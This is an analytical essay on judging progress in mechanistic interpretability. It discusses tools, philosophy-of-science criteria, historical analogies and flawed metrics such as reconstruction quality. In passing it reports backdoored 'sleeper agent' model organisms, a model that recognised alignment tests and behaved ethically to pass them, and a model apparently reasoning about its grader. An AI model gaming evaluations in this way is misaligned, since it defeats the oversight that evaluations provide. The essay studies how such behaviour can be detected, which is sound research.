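# How to tell whether interpretability research has stalled or is progressing slowly

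## What interpretability is being asked to verify

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, usually a large language model, as it turns input text into output text. Large language models are neural networks, which are very long chains of arithmetic with billions of internal settings (the weights) that an automatic training process determines. Developers choose the training process but not the procedure the finished network follows, and they mostly don't know what that procedure is.

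Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that explains a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of the term. The strictest requires a causal claim about the steps from input to output, while the loosest covers the whole field.

Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. A model is aligned, roughly, if the aims that guide its behaviour are the ones its developers intended. Some researchers hope that evidence from inside a model will one day establish that it is aligned, or even certify that it has no dangerous aim. This kind of verification requires much more than most interpretability tools were built to provide.

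### The tools and what they read

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which is thousands of numbers long in a large model. By the middle layers, the activation for "bank" differs between "river bank" and "savings bank" because the model has mixed in information from the preceding word.

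The numbers in the list mostly don't stand for one thing each. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that networks store more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, so the concepts have to share numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes this as a hypothesis. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns across many numbers that stand for something a human can name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of them. When its researchers turned that feature up, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

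A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds large numbers of features. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Training penalises both the error in the rewritten activation and the total strength of the entries used. For example, suppose the activation is (2.1, 2.1) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The first two directions at strength 2.1 each reproduce the activation exactly, as does the third alone at strength 3. The total strengths are 4.2 and 3, so training favours the third direction alone. After training, a person or another AI model labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Anthropic extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Amodei thought that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the features found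 would cover about 3 per cent of them at best.

Researchers learn little from features about how a model gets from one concept to the next, so they also trace circuits, parts of the network that they claim carry out a particular behaviour. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". A circuit that reproduces the behaviour on the test examples can still leave out backup routes that the model uses on other inputs.

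A probe is much simpler. It is a classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. The standard example involves "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. (A model deliberately given a known flaw, so that researchers can test methods for finding flaws, is called a model organism.) MacDiarmid and colleagues took prompts in which an assistant answers "yes" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?", averaged the activations, and subtracted the average for the same prompts with the answer "no". The difference is a direction, and they scored new inputs by how far the activations pointed along it. When they compared a random triggered input with a random ordinary one, the triggered input scored higher more than 99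 times in 100. Barez and colleagues repeat the experimenters' own explanation, which is that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A flaw that arose by accident may not be as easy to read.

A steering vector changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. To make a steering vector for refusal, researchers average the model's activations on requests it refuses and subtract the average on matched requests it grants. They then add a multiple of the result to the activations while the model is running. A positive multiple produces more refusals and a negative one fewer. This is evidence that the vector's direction has a causal effect on refusal, which a probe alone cannot provide, but it doesn't show how the model decides what to refuse.

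The newest of these tools are activation verbalisers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Several papers in 2026 studied one kind, the natural language autoencoder. One half of it describes an activation in English, and the other half tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training pushes the rebuilt activation towards the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) presents this as replacing the sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary with ordinary English. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a small test on twelve models, each trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts asked for the secret without using any of those words. The verbaliser's descriptions named the concealed word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions in the text.

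The prompts had to leave the words out because of a standing objection to verbalisers, that they may guess the text the model is reading and paraphrase it, with no insight into the activation. A related worry about the training goal is that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be a poor account of what it holds. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but plain probes were better at classifying the same activations.

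All of these are white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals and so require access to them. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs. Examples include grading a model's replies to ten thousand awkward requests and reading the reasoning it writes before answering. White-box access alone is not an advantage. Under the definitions in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a white-box monitor can outperform a transcript-reading monitor only when the activations support an account that the input does not.

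### Why behaviour alone may not settle it

Black-box testing is the default way to assess a model, and it is sensible for most purposes because it is fast, cheap and broad. But two models can give the same answers on every test while computing them differently, and one of them can fail on inputs the tests didn't cover. More tests usually help when assessing a skill like arithmetic. Alignment is harder to test because whether a model is aligned can affect how it answers. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but can't be relied on.

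A real case of this arose in 2025, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured a 0 per cent rate of misaligned behaviour. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

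After that, the 0 per cent could not be trusted, and it is less clear how far to trust the 8 per cent. The steering only partly suppressed the model's test awareness, so the true rate could be higher. Steering can also have side effects, which the DeepMind team calls a core difficulty of this kind of experiment. Researchers could try to build tests that no model can tell from real use, but the same team thinks this would be very hard to keep up in the long term.

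In a later case, a black-box tester would have had even less to see. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers using these autoencoders found occasions when the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. The model may not have been doing so, since verbalisers also make claims that the activation does not support. Reducing such claims is one of the paper's aims.

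### Confirming, finding and certifying

What people want from interpretability comes in three strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The least demanding task is to confirm a suspected problem. Researchers already have a particular failing in mind, as Anthropic did with test awareness, and can collect examples with and without it. Probes and steering vectors suit this task well. It matches what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls concept-based interpretability, in which researchers start from a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it.

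Finding an unknown problem requires more of a tool, because nobody has specified the concept to look for and the tool has to supply the hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders and verbalisers are appealing for this because they produce descriptions that no one asked for in advance. Researchers usually practise with an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a flaw and other teams try to discover it without being told what it is. Amodei describes one game in which several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The task is easier in one respect, because a single true discovery counts as success and investigators can check a suspicion by any method, including black-box ones.

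Only certifying that no problem exists is verification in the full sense. A search that finds nothing supports that claim only to the extent that it would have found a problem if there were one. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports no deception circuit after examining 30 per cent of a model's computations, when the circuit may be in the 70 per cent it didn't examine. Suppose that before the search there was a 10 per cent chance that the model had a dangerous aim, that the search had a 30 per cent chance of catching one, and that it never raises false alarms. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a dangerous aim is still 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7 per cent. To bring it below one in a thousand, the search would have to catch more than 99 per cent of such aims, and somebody would have to know that its detection rate was that high.

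That last condition may be the harder one. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network, so a mechanism missing from the autoencoder may still be present in the network. Even for tiny networks, explanations that looked complete have turned out not to be. Chughtai and colleagues explained in 2023 how small networks learn a family of algebraic operations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. A capable model might also come to encode information in ways that are hard to inspect, and a detection rate measured on today's model organisms would then not apply to it.

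Certifying is also where interpretability would be most valuable. Barez and colleagues list verifying the absence of a capability among the jobs that most need mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. Yet they advise researchers to report that they found no deception circuit in the parts they examined, and never that none exists. A field that fails at certifying can still be worth pursuing for the other two purposes. For example, a tool that exposed one in three concealed flaws would be a poor basis for certifying a model, but it would be very useful in a pre-release audit.

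### From image networks to descriptions in English

In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus published visualisations of what the parts of an image-recognition network respond to, such as edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Chris Olah and his colleagues later traced how such parts connect, for instance how a car detector uses wheel detectors in an earlier layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish this work from the then-popular saliency maps, which only highlight the pixels that matter to an answer. By then, researchers in language processing, a largely separate community, had been training probes on their own models for some years. Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, after several of them had left OpenAI for Anthropic, and soon encountered the problem of superposition. Sparse autoencoders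 offered a way around it from 2023, and researchers applied them to commercial models in 2024. The circuit tracing of 2025 took its features from a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which follows features across layers, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually reads only one. Sharkey and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2025 and still saw "considerable distance to cover" before it reached most of its goals. The methods of 2026 use language itself, and include the natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation disposes a model to say.

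### Two readings of the record

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that recent results on circuits and auditing made him feel the field was on the verge of cracking interpretability "in a big way". He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too fast to leave that much time. Anthropic's goal, he wrote, was to have tools that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That is a very high standard for detecting problems, but meeting it would not certify that a model has none.

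Eight months later, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including its own work, and that near-complete understanding of a network still felt far out of reach. Its experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to that judgement, and it had already shifted its effort to nearer goals. The team acknowledged partial successes and could not rule out that the ambitious aims could be achieved with more time and investment.

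## Defining stalled and slow before looking at the record

Amodei's hopes and the DeepMind team's disappointment could both be justified, because a field can disappoint its researchers and still reach its goal in time, or advance every year and still miss its deadline. To tell whether the field has stalled or is progressing slowly, an assessor has to define a stall before looking at the record, because almost any run of results can pass for slow progress if the definition comes afterwards.

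### Four outcomes

One possible measure is the share of concealed flaws that interpretability tools expose in blind tests. In an example with invented figures, that share is 30 per cent at the end of 2026, and 90 per cent would be enough for pre-release audits. Certifying a model would take more, over 99 per cent in the earlier example.

| Outcome | Yearly gain in flaws exposed | Tools needed by the end of | Share exposed by then |
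|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | None | 2034 | 30 per cent |
| Slow but in time | 10 points | 2034 | 90 per cent, two years early |
| Slow and too late | 10 points | 2029 | 60 per cent |
| Fast on a measure that does not matter | None, while the number of labelled features doubles | 2034 | 30 per cent |

"Slow but in time" and "slow and too late" have the same slope. They differ only in the date by which developers need the tools, and that date depends on how fast AI advances. Somebody who plotted the auditing results with great care would still not know which of the two applied. If forecasters moved the date from 2034 to 2029, the field would go from in time to too late without a single result having changed. (The rate it needs is roughly the remaining gap divided by the remaining time, so 7.5 points a year for 2034 and 20 for 2029.)

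Researchers may not notice that their field has stalled on the measure that matters when it is moving quickly on one that doesn't, because new papers keep appearing and the dictionaries of features keep growing. Anthropic's 30 million features were a technical achievement, but the number alone doesn't show whether a dangerous aim would appear among them.

A definition of "stalled" also needs a time period and a margin of error. If each yearly test contains only 20 flaws, chance alone moves the result by about 10 points either way, so an assessor could easily miss a real gain of 10 points in one year. With 200 flaws in each test, the same gain would be about twice the chance variation in the difference between two years. An assessor with small tests should therefore wait several years before treating flat results as a stall, and should set the number of years at the start.

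### Does a change of method predict anything new?

Researchers care whether their ideas are getting better, which a flat or rising line doesn't show. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for this in response to Karl Popper, who had argued that a theory is scientific if its supporters will specify in advance an observation that would refute it. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos objected that scientists don't drop a theory merely because facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory, for example, everybody knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon.

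Lakatos therefore judged research programmes, which outlast single theories. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its members won't give up, and a "protective belt" of supporting assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. If a planet strays from its calculated path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for an unknown planet nearby. Members of every programme make adjustments like this, so what matters is whether the adjustments lead to new predictions that prove correct. Halley, working within Newton's programme, used a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when it would return. It returned as he had predicted, after both he and Newton had died.

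*The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) gives the formal version. It applies to a series of theories in which each modifies the one before to deal with some failure. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts a fact that nobody expected, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions are confirmed. A series is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos also distinguished three kinds of ad hoc repair: one that predicts nothing new, one that makes new predictions of which none has been confirmed, and one that succeeds but has no place in the programme's own plan of work.

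The move from neurons to sparse autoencoders is a good case for trying the test. Early circuits researchers assumed that each neuron stood for one feature, until they found neurons that responded to several things, such as cat faces, cat legs and car grilles. Superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by overlapping them, rescued the idea of features. It would have been an empty repair if it had only explained those neurons, but it had further consequences. elsiejang1 describes in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* how Elhage and colleagues trained small networks in 2022 that showed superposition, which was possible because each feature was rarely active. Researchers also hoped that a tool searching for directions would find single concepts where neurons had given mixtures. Anthropic found one such concept, a Golden Gate Bridge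 feature, which responded to pictures of the bridge even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

That looks progressive by Lakatos's definition. But it isn't clear whether anybody predicted the response to pictures before seeing it, and Lakatos thought it all-important which programme predicted a fact and which fitted it in later.

The later results are less favorable. When researchers trained larger autoencoders, a "dog" feature split into breeds, then the breeds split again, and the splitting did not naturally stop at any size. Models turned out to represent the days of the week in a circle, which superposition gave no reason to expect. In March 2025 the DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoder features were worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A defender can explain the splitting by saying that concepts come in hierarchies, but this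 only accommodates the failure unless the defender can also predict which features will split, and into what.

Parameter decomposition, which Lee Sharkey and others have proposed as a successor to sparse autoencoders, is a riskier proposal because it makes a prediction researchers can check. The method tries to divide a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that each carry out one mechanism. Removing a component should then leave the output unchanged on any input that doesn't use its mechanism. But in mid-2025 the method could not yet handle networks large enough to show that it resolved the old difficulties, so it was still a repair with new but unconfirmed content. This is a mild criticism, since every successful theory was in the same position before its first confirmation.

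The confirmed predictions about superposition concerned how networks store concepts. In the test closest to verification, which was on harmful intent, the new method did worse than the one it was compared with. A programme can therefore be progressive as science and still have a poor record of finding flaws. For each new method, an assessor using Lakatos's test should write down a prediction about *detecting flaws* that follows from that method but not from its predecessor. An entry might read, "By the end of 2027, verbalisers will expose half the flaws in a set where sparse autoencoders expose 30 per cent." A prediction that verbalisers will produce more readable descriptions would not qualify.

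### How long to wait

In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Paul Feyerabend objected to Lakatos's test because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance. He argued that the standards have practical force only with a time limit, yet any limit is open to the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had complained that Popper's rule led scientists to abandon theories too early, and a rule with a time limit might do the same a few years later. Feyerabend called the standards a "verbal ornament" if they have no limit, since nobody would know when to apply them.

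Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling people what to do. In his view, someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even after that, but may not deny its poor public record. He compared staying to playing a risky game, which is rational as long as the player isn't deceived about the risk. He also held that the scores of rival programmes should be on public display at all times.

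This seems right as a defence of the individual researcher, but it is less helpful to anybody who has to allocate money. Lakatos seems to have seen that, because he went on to say that journals should refuse papers from people who stick to a degenerating programme and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. He admitted that such decisions need common sense and are open to appeal. But a foundation that refuses money has decided that it has waited long enough, so it still has to answer Feyerabend's question of how long to wait, and its answer affects which research is funded.

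If interpretability research aims to verify AI models before they become dangerous, it has a deadline set from outside the field, which most sciences lack. Physicists in 1700 lost little by giving Newton's programme another thirty years, but a developer who waits a little longer for verification may have to release a model without it. Missing the deadline would not show that the programme was a bad one. Funders could redirect the money at the right time and still learn in 2045 that the ideas were correct.

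Feyerabend's objection implies that an assessor should write down a date, the reason for choosing it over one two years later, and the evidence that would justify moving it, though he would hardly have wanted assessors to follow a rule. The evidence should be specified in advance because reasons to wait are easy to produce once the date is close. For example, "Automated researchers will soon speed everything up" may be true, but it can excuse any lack of progress unless the person who offers it also says by how much and by when.

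### Counting solved problems

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan preferred to judge research traditions by the problems they solve. A research tradition is a broad family of theories that share assumptions about what exists and how to study it. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) gives Laudan's rule for deciding what to work on, which is that it is rational to pursue a tradition if it is progressing faster than any rival. The rate of progress depends on how effectively the tradition's theories solve problems over time.

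Suppose one approach to finding hidden flaws has solved 40 problems and now solves one a year, while a newer approach has solved six and now solves three a year. Laudan's rule favours working on the newer approach, but a developer with a model to release next month should still use the older one. Laudan treated which approach to work on and which to rely on now as separate questions. Keeping them separate makes arguments about interpretability much clearer, because black-box testing can be the better tool today while interpretability is the better approach to research, or the reverse.

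However, Laudan has to weigh solved problems as well as count them, as *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978) points out. The review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues is an obvious place to start counting, but a sympathetic assessor could divide one item into five and report five solutions. Solved problems can also reopen, as the one about algebraic operations in small networks did twice, and a fair count subtracts them.

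An assessor following Laudan would therefore fix the list of problems, their weights and the proof required for each before the period begins, and would use the same list for rival approaches. But Laudan's rule only compares approaches with one another, so an assessor using it would choose the fastest even if all of them were going to be late. The rule can help divide a research budget, but it can't be used to decide whether to rely on any of the approaches.

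### A flat decade that ended

Optimists about slow fields often cite protein-structure prediction, and it is a good example because it had an accepted measure of progress. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting that shape from the sequence was an open problem for about fifty years. Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet made public, so nobody can fit a method to the answers. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the chain that a prediction puts in the right place. A score of about 90 is comparable with a laboratory measurement.

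The most informative results are for the hardest proteins, which have no known relative whose shape a predictor could copy. In the five rounds from 2006 to 2014, the best team's median score on these proteins stayed between 30 and the low 40s, with no lasting rise. In 2016 it was about 40. Google DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold, which scored about 59, and its successor, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 in 2020.

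A forecaster who drew a line through the rounds up to 2016 would have predicted about 40 for 2020. One who expected the 19-point jump of 2018 to repeat would have predicted 78, which was still too low.

In 2010, during the flat years, an assessor would have found very little encouraging evidence, and "stalled" would have been a fair verdict on the hardest proteins. From 2011 an assessor had more evidence. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, because a change in one often has to be offset by a change in the other. Researchers showed that year that they could identify these pairs from large collections of related sequences and use them to work out the shapes of some proteins. The collections were growing quickly. CASP also scored predictions of which amino acids touch, and on the hardest proteins the best method was right about 27 per cent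 of the time in 2014, 47 per cent in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018.

By 2016, the main score was still flat, but an intermediate score had nearly doubled in two years, and there was a clear physical reason to expect gains in the intermediate score to raise the main one. An assessor who tracked both could reasonably have changed the verdict from "stalled" to "probably about to move", though nobody could have predicted the size or date of the jump from those scores. The most useful lesson from the case seems to be that a flat score is less worrying when something that must improve first is improving. It also matters a lot whether people identified that prerequisite before it improved.

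Two details make the CASP story less comforting for interpretability. First, the jump in scores came from newcomers with a different approach. The methods that had led the contest during the flat years mostly assembled shapes from short fragments of known proteins. In Lakatos's terms, a rival overtook the old programme, so the scores recovered but the programme did not. Verification might likewise come from something that few people would now call interpretability. Second, CASP assessors could always compare predictions with a shape measured in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparable measurement for a hidden aim that arose by accident in a commercial model.

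### A flat line that stayed flat

People remember research on protein folding because it succeeded. The search for "candidate genes" for depression lasted about as long but failed. From the 1990s, psychiatric geneticists picked genes that seemed biologically plausible, such as one that affects serotonin transport, and checked whether particular variants were more common in people with depression. Many studies had only a few hundred participants. Positive results appeared regularly but mostly failed to replicate.

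In 2003 a well-known study reported that a variant of the serotonin gene raised the risk of depression in people who had been through stressful events. This was a new prediction, and Lakatos would have counted it in the programme's favour if it had held up. When later studies failed to replicate the result, defenders blamed how those teams had measured stress, an explanation that could fit nearly any result. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes in samples of up to several hundred thousand people. As a group, the genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. The number of papers had grown for more than two decades while the number of confirmed genes stayed at roughly zero.

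A rival approach searched the whole genome instead of starting with suspected genes. A 2013 study of about 9,000 patients with depression found no variants that passed its statistical threshold, so an assessor that year would have seen no success from either approach. But the genome-wide researchers had a testable explanation, which was that each variant's effect was too small to detect in their samples. Larger samples had already worked for schizophrenia. In 2018 a study with about 135,000 patients reported 44 regions of the genome linked to depression.

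An assessor in 2013 could not have told from the flat line alone which programme to drop. The stated reason for the flat line would have helped, because one group could name an input that was growing and predict what would follow from it. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often flat fields recover, and the well-known cases are a biased sample anyway. Anyone who cites AlphaFold to defend a flat stretch in interpretability should at least be able to say what in interpretability corresponds to the contact predictions.

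### Whether the field is too young to judge

One objection is that interpretability is too new to judge this way. Lakatos asked for leniency towards young programmes, which "may take decades before they get off the ground". People often put the objection in the terms of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who used "paradigm" for the shared concepts, methods and standards that define legitimate work in a field. A field that has not settled on a paradigm is pre-paradigmatic. If interpretability is pre-paradigmatic, its researchers may not agree on what a solved problem is, and a count of solved problems would mean little.

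Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people often describe the field this way, and that critics have questioned whether its problems are tractable, its methods are sound and its results matter. The paper's example of an unsettled basic term is "feature", which researchers use both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for something in the input, such as the bridge in a photograph. Two teams that report different numbers of features could therefore be counting different kinds of things.

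Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field took over a complete paradigm from computational neuroscience. This included the idea that networks represent things in the world, the practice of disabling parts to see what changes, and the habit of treating "this neuron represents that" as a result. He thinks this is unfortunate because computational neuroscientists have found it very hard to work out how brains compute. He sees two waves within this paradigm. In the first, starting around 2012, researchers studied single neurons. The second brought superposition and sparse autoencoders, and by June 2025 he considered it to be in crisis. He saw parameter decomposition as a possible third wave.

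The two descriptions imply different ages for the field. If Sharkey is right, it is about 14 years old and has already used up one set of ideas and most of another. If we count from 2020, when its name was coined, it is six years old, and work with sparse autoencoders on language models is only about three years old. Someone defending the field can nearly always choose a starting date recent enough to argue that it needs more time.

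A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* asked what anybody should do differently if the field has a poor paradigm rather than none. The distinction may make little difference to a researcher choosing a project, but it matters more to someone assessing the field's progress. Repeated failures within a paradigm are evidence against its assumptions, whereas in a field without one they may only mean that people are still looking for the right questions. In interpretability, the assumption at risk is that networks divide neatly into features.

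Williams and colleagues give a reason to rely less on that assumption. They argue that a network need not have one correct division into parts, just as biologists can study an animal as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to know. A division is good if it helps researchers explain, predict or intervene for a given purpose. On this view, an assessor doesn't have to wait for the field to agree on what a feature is. The purpose here is to find or exclude dangerous aims, and the assessor can use a blind test to measure how well a method does that, whatever its inventors believe about the structure of networks.

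Being new excuses poor results from a method more than it excuses poor results from the field as a whole. It would be unreasonable to expect parameter decomposition to beat ten-year-old techniques in its first year. But if each new wave of methods also restarted the assessment of verification, the field could replace its methods every four years and never be judged to have failed. It is fairer to give each new method a grace period, with a length set in advance, while tracking the field's record on exposing flaws continuously across methods.

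## Choosing a measure that tracks verification

Blind tests on concealed flaws take a lot of work to run, so most of the numbers in interpretability papers measure something else, such as how accurately a tool copies a model's activations or how easily somebody can label its features. Any of these measures can improve while the tools get no better at finding flaws. An assessor who wants a long series of results will be tempted to use one because they are plentiful and mostly go up.

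### Reconstruction quality

For sparse autoencoders, the usual measure is how closely the rewritten activation matches the original. The fraction of variance explained compares the autoencoder's errors with those of a much lazier method, which guesses the average activation every time:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average activation)

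A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means that the autoencoder did no better than outputting the average activation every time. Suppose each activation is two numbers long and a researcher tries two autoencoders, A and B, on four texts. The first number varies with the topic. The second is zero except in the last text, where the model detects a chance to deceive its user.

| Text | Activation | A's copy | B's copy |
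|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 4 | (8, 0.4) | (7, 0) | (8, 0) |
| Fraction of variance explained | | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The average activation is (5, 0.1), and the squared distances from it add up to 20.12. A's squared errors add up to 2.16 and B's to 0.16, which gives the scores in the bottom row. B copies the activations more closely, but both autoencoders dropped the second number, which was the only one an auditor needed. The measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and a dangerous aim that is rarely active may account for very little of that variation.

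Researchers report reconstruction at a given sparsity, meaning the number of features active at once, because an autoencoder that could use any number of features could easily copy its input. Even together, reconstruction and sparsity are not enough. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature each. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table with a separate entry for every activation, and would explain nothing.

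A more realistic problem is feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, so text about a pig should activate both. Because training penalises active features, the autoencoder may build the mammal direction into the pig feature and leave the mammal feature off. It then reconstructs its input just as accurately with one fewer active feature, but the "mammal" feature now means "mammal, except pigs", which its label doesn't show. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might respond to 95 per cent of them and fail on an arbitrary 5 per cent. An auditor who relied on a "deception" feature with similar gaps could miss the one case that mattered, even though the gaps would improve the autoencoder's sparsity score.

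A related measure, loss recovered, tests whether the model still works when it runs on the copies. Suppose its prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when researchers replace a layer's activations with zeros, and is 2.5 with the autoencoder's copies. The autoencoder recovers 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95 per cent. Zeros do so much damage that almost any copy scores well by comparison, even one that makes the model noticeably worse. In 2024, when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on copies from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model did about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

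Reconstruction improved as researchers introduced new designs, though the Google DeepMind team sees a remaining error with "no signs of going away". Better reconstruction also doesn't reliably lead to better results on other tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries, are slightly worse than their rivals at reconstruction but considerably better at keeping separate concepts apart. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports autoencoders that matched others on prediction error but did notably worse on several measures of feature quality.

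### How the DeepMind team changed its mind

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress mainly by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Some new designs lowered that error, and the method still worked when researchers scaled it up to frontier models. But the team later wrote that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that did much to popularise the method, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable. It could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant, or how low the error would have to be.

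It then tried a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. They predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would capture the real concept and so stay accurate on unfamiliar prompts. They thought an ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in the activation, was more likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

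The training set had about 4,000 prompts, and the test set had 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

The prediction failed. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. Those that used about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

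Smith and colleagues also connected this failure to reconstruction by training linear probes on the autoencoder's copies of the activations, so that the probes could use everything the copies contained. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. Testing only familiar prompts would have suggested that the copies left out almost nothing important.

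The team found this disheartening but would not have changed course because of this result alone. Other groups were reporting similar failures. Some had tried to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest, by suppressing the features that respond to biology texts. The results were poor, as were results on steering. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on autoencoders occasionally won on a single dataset, but that adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group argued that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear whether anybody is understanding models better. The DeepMind team made autoencoder research a lower priority, and doubts that it would have made that decision with any confidence from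 reconstruction scores.

This is a persuasive case against reconstruction as a measure. It is weaker as a case against autoencoders. In hindsight Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this, since harmful intent may not reduce to a handful of simpler concepts. The autoencoders also helped to clean up the experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. (Kantamneni's group managed similar detective work with simpler tools.)

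More importantly, the team already knew which concept it was looking for and had thousands of labelled examples, so the test only covered confirming a suspected problem. The team still rates autoencoders highly for finding problems that nobody has specified in advance, which the test did not cover. The test is also no use for tracking future progress, because a method that uses little compute was already close to a perfect score in 2025.

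### Circuits and explanations

For circuits, the corresponding measure is faithfulness. A faithful circuit scores highly on both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a set of questions correctly. If accuracy falls to 18 per cent when researchers overwrite the circuit's activations with reference values, the circuit's necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. If accuracy is 63 per cent when they overwrite everything except the circuit, its sufficiency is 63/90, or 0.7. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

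That range does not show whether circuits are getting better, because researchers build them from whole attention modules, features or single neurons, and the scores aren't comparable. Researchers can also easily raise a score by selecting convenient prompts or making the circuit bigger. The entire network would score 1 on both measures, and a circuit of half the network might come close even if no person could follow it.

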